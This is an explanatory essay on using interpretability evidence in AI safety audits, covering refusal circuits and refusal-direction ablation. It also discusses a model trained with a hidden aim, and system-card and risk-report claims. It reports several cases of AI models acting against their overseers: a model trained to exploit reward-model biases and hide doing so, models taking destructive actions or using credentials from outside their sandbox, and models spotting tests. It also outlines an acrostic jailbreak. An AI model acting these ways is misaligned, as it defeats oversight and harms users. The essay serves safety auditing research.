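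One of their prompts asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will advertise either one alone. The refusal therefore depends on something like an AND of the two chemicals. Claude's refusals usually begin "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I".

They also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently contributed to refusals. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, activate more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. This is good evidence about the "harmful" part of the auditor's rule but no evidence about the authorisation part, since testing that part would require pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user is authorised.

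The study also examined a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. It hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. The model worked out each letter separately and never combined them internally, so it wrote the word before it had represented what the request was about. It began to comply, then refused in its next sentence. Just after it wrote the word, its features for harmful requests were only weakly active. When the researchers strongly activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, the harmful-request features became active too, and the model could refuse at once.

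The route from the internal "harmful request" variable to refusal seems to have been working, but the variable wasn't active when it should have been. The auditor therefore needs evidence both that the variable causes refusal and that it is active whenever a request is harmful. A circuit can be an excellent account of how the variable causes refusals even if the variable is inactive for many harmful requests.

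The opposite failure also occurs. According to *Minionese* (2026), researchers reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activity controlled refusal, at least in English. Later work found families of such directions, and separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In some jailbreaks, a model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. A monitor that reads this representation of harm might catch these jailbreaks, but could miss the hidden-word jailbreak until the model had begun to answer.

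*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ranks 260,956 connections in a language model by how much they contribute to a refusal direction, then tests the top 3,000 on 64 harmful prompts that were not used to find them.

| Condition | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 6.3% |
| Only the selected connections keep their original values | 95.3% |
| Selected connections disabled | 20.3% |

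About 1 per cent of the connections are enough to restore refusals on these prompts. Disabling three random sets of matching connections barely changed the model's tendency to refuse, so general damage alone doesn't explain the result.

The paper also measures the log-odds of refusing at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Disabling the selected connections lowered the average from 4.9 to −9.7, or from odds of about 140 to 1 for refusal to about 17,000 to 1 against it. The model still refused 13 of the 64 prompts when it wrote full answers. An auditor who had only the log-odds would have expected almost no refusals. The paper limits its main claim to the end-of-prompt measure and doesn't claim that all refusal depends on one direction.

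Even if the model had refused all 64 prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 4.6 per cent (95 per cent upper bound). Because all 64 prompts were harmful, a circuit that always refuses would have done just as well.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) first checks refusal directions in two small models on new harmful and harmless instructions. It then changes the same directions in conversations where users disclose suicidal thoughts, when refusing to engage may itself do harm. It compares the effects with those of random directions of the same size. A test like this can show whether a variable found on standard requests still controls refusals in a very different kind of conversation. This matters because circuits often fail to transfer even between close variants of one task.

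### A model with a known hidden aim

Concealed aims are harder to test than refusals because the model may behave well whenever it has a reason to. Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The model they studied had learned from invented documents that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases and to keep quiet about doing so.

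The researchers found a feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, even when the topic had nothing to do with the biases. When they presented the same text without the conversation format, it was active in only one of 100. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
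| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

Each law-school figure comes from 50 answers, so even the zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent. The model also had other routes to some of these behaviours. When it suggested chocolate as an ingredient for soup, most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking, and the bias features contributed only weakly. Suppressing the bias features still changed that answer to "vegetables", but an auditor shouldn't assume that removing a hidden aim removes every behaviour that came with it.

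This is impressive evidence that a concealed aim can leave a visible trace. But the researchers knew what the aim was, and they had trained their replacement model on data that included the documents about the biases. An auditor with an ordinary model doesn't know which aim to look for, or whether there is one. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence against a concealed aim than this feature is for one.

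Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their examples "existence proofs", which can't guarantee that the same mechanism operates elsewhere. A graph gives only hypotheses about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. It also doesn't explain how the model directs its attention, which was important in the jailbreak. In another case study, they had to make changes much larger than the features' normal activity to alter the model's answers, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

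### Internal evidence in system cards and safety cases

Developers have begun to use evidence about a model's internals when they argue that it is safe to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A system card is less formal and reports the tests a developer ran on a model. Anthropic's recent documents show how evidence about internals fits into both.

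Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" among the reasons for thinking that its models couldn't undermine its tests of their alignment, along with the models' limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of their ability to commit sabotage. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which Anthropic published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of investigation inside recent models. It refers readers to the system cards for details and gives no set of inputs or error rate with the claim. That seems acceptable for a minor reassurance, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

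In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic makes a more specific claim. It writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". The wording doesn't specify how many actions the researchers analysed or how often the analysis might be wrong. Such claims also depend on how people label features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A label could fit the examples that suggested it even though the feature represents something broader on other inputs, as with the copying unit labelled "both inputs are true".

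Claims about behaviour usually come with clearer conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 specifies that its tests of the model as an agent left out the extra safeguards used in production. In those tests, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models compared, but refused malicious requests least often. In longer conversations, its results improved for biological weapons and got worse for surveillance, a difference that a single claim about "harmful requests" would hide. The figures for Mythos 5.2 are also easy to interpret. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (a restricted environment) in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping.

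The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis, points out that many of the later claims depend on this one, because they rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it.

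How much we should be reassured by finding no sign of a harmful hidden aim depends on the detection rate of our checks. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that a model has such an aim, and then find no sign of one. The chance falls to about 0.6 per cent if our checks would have caught the aim 95 per cent of the time, but only to about 8 per cent if they would have caught it 20 per cent of the time. Internal evidence could help by raising the detection rate, but only if somebody has measured how often it detects aims that are present. Models with deliberately planted aims allow such a measurement, at least for aims similar to the planted ones.

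Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would also undermine the calculation for 3,000 tests, because a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test isn't showing how it behaves in use. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic uses interpretability alongside monitoring during training, transcript reviews and external testing.

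### What an auditor could conclude on each view

Suppose the developer gives the auditor two results. The model made no mistakes on 3,000 ordinary requests, none of which contained a false claim of authorisation. Researchers also found a circuit with variables for "harmful" and "authorised", and swapping their values gave the predicted answer in 98 per cent of trials.

A strict auditor would conclude that the model doesn't implement the rule under this alignment map, because 2 per cent of the swaps failed. The auditor could still call the circuit a useful approximate description. An auditor who accepts a tolerance could conclude that the model implements the rule for requests like those tested, if the developer had set a 5 per cent limit on failed swaps before the experiment. This auditor should still withhold judgement on false claims, because the average over other requests is no evidence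 about that row.

Suppose the model answers a harmful request from someone who falsely claims to be authorised. An auditor who distinguishes having a rule from following it would check the model's internal variable for "authorised". If the variable was correctly set to "no" and something later overrode it, there is a reasonable case that the model has the rule but failed to follow it. If typing the claim changed the variable to "yes", the variable probably stands for "claims to be authorised", and the model has a proxy instead of the rule. To fix the problem, engineers would need to know which of these happened, though the harm is the same in both cases.

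An auditor who ties the claim to stated inputs would say that it still holds for the 3,000 ordinary requests and never covered false claims. This is correct, but it would hardly reassure a customer who had read only "refuses unauthorised harmful requests". On all four views, the auditor had no good reason to approve the model for false claims before anyone had tested it on them.

### Whether internal evidence can carry the argument

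Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", which they can now discover only in practice. That would meet the auditor's need, since it would cover requests that nobody had thought of. An older critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

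Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither internal methods nor behavioural tests are likely to be highly reliable for AI systems much more capable than people. He agrees that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but thinks people who stress this often overlook equally serious problems with internal methods. These methods are prone to error, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, because researchers may have missed one.

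One commenter on Nanda's post suggests that if we understood 99.9 per cent of a model, we could get round this by running only the part we understood. Another replies that explanations so far have accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Nanda adds that a reconstruction we seem to understand may still carry information that nobody has noticed. These replies seem right about current methods, but they don't show that the suggestion could never work.

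Nanda still values interpretability as one check among several, because it may catch problems that tests of behaviour miss. Suppose tests of behaviour miss a hidden aim 10 per cent of the time and an internal check misses it 30 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, both miss it only 3 per cent of the time. If the internal check fails in every case where the tests fail, the combined figure stays at 10 per cent. A rather poor check can therefore be worth having if it fails in different cases from the tests.

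One commenter notes that companies put a lot of effort into making a model's answers seem friendly, so its internal activity could be a more reliable guide than what it writes. But several checks can share a weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that many of the evaluators for that model came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts were stated more confidently than the methods justified, though it does not claim that the model was unsafe.

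*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) shifts the emphasis from completely reverse-engineering models to methods that researchers can test on concrete safety tasks. This makes the evidence easier to use in an audit. A method that detects 18 of 20 planted aims has a measured success rate even if it explains the model incompletely, while a circuit diagram may not have one.

### A scoped claim and what would withdraw it

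For the refusal circuit, a claim limited to stated inputs might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with the developer's standard instructions |
| Inputs | Single requests in English, on listed topics, sampled separately for each row of the truth table |
| Rule | Refuse if the request is harmful and the authorisation signal is off |
| Behaviour | No failures in 3,000 independent tests per row, so each failure rate is below 0.16% with 95% confidence overall |
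| Circuit | Adding or removing a typed claim changes the probability of refusal by at most 2 percentage points in 3,000 new pairs of requests |
| Not covered | Other languages, long conversations, later versions and people searching for a failure |

The circuit result would need a further check that the named components carry the effect of the authorisation signal. For example, researchers could swap the components' activity between requests with the signal on and off. Without such a check, the result would be only about the whole model's behaviour.

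The developer should also decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the claim. One failure in 3,000 new tests of a row wouldn't be enough, because a model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. Eight failures would be strong evidence against a rate that low, since the chance of so many is only about 1 per cent. If a single wording makes the model fail every time, the developer should immediately withdraw the claim for requests of that kind, however rare they are. The same applies if typed claims turn out to change the internal variable for "authorised". If the model is retrained, the claim should be suspended until the tests are repeated.

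Incomplete coverage is another reason to revise a claim. In an assessment of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic says it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar correction. Anthropic's February risk report had left out the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback, and Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

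New incidents can lower confidence even when they don't refute a specific result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Outside reviewers can help find such problems earlier. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To check a claim about a circuit, an outside reviewer would need the test requests, the alignment map and enough access to the model to try the rows the developer left out.
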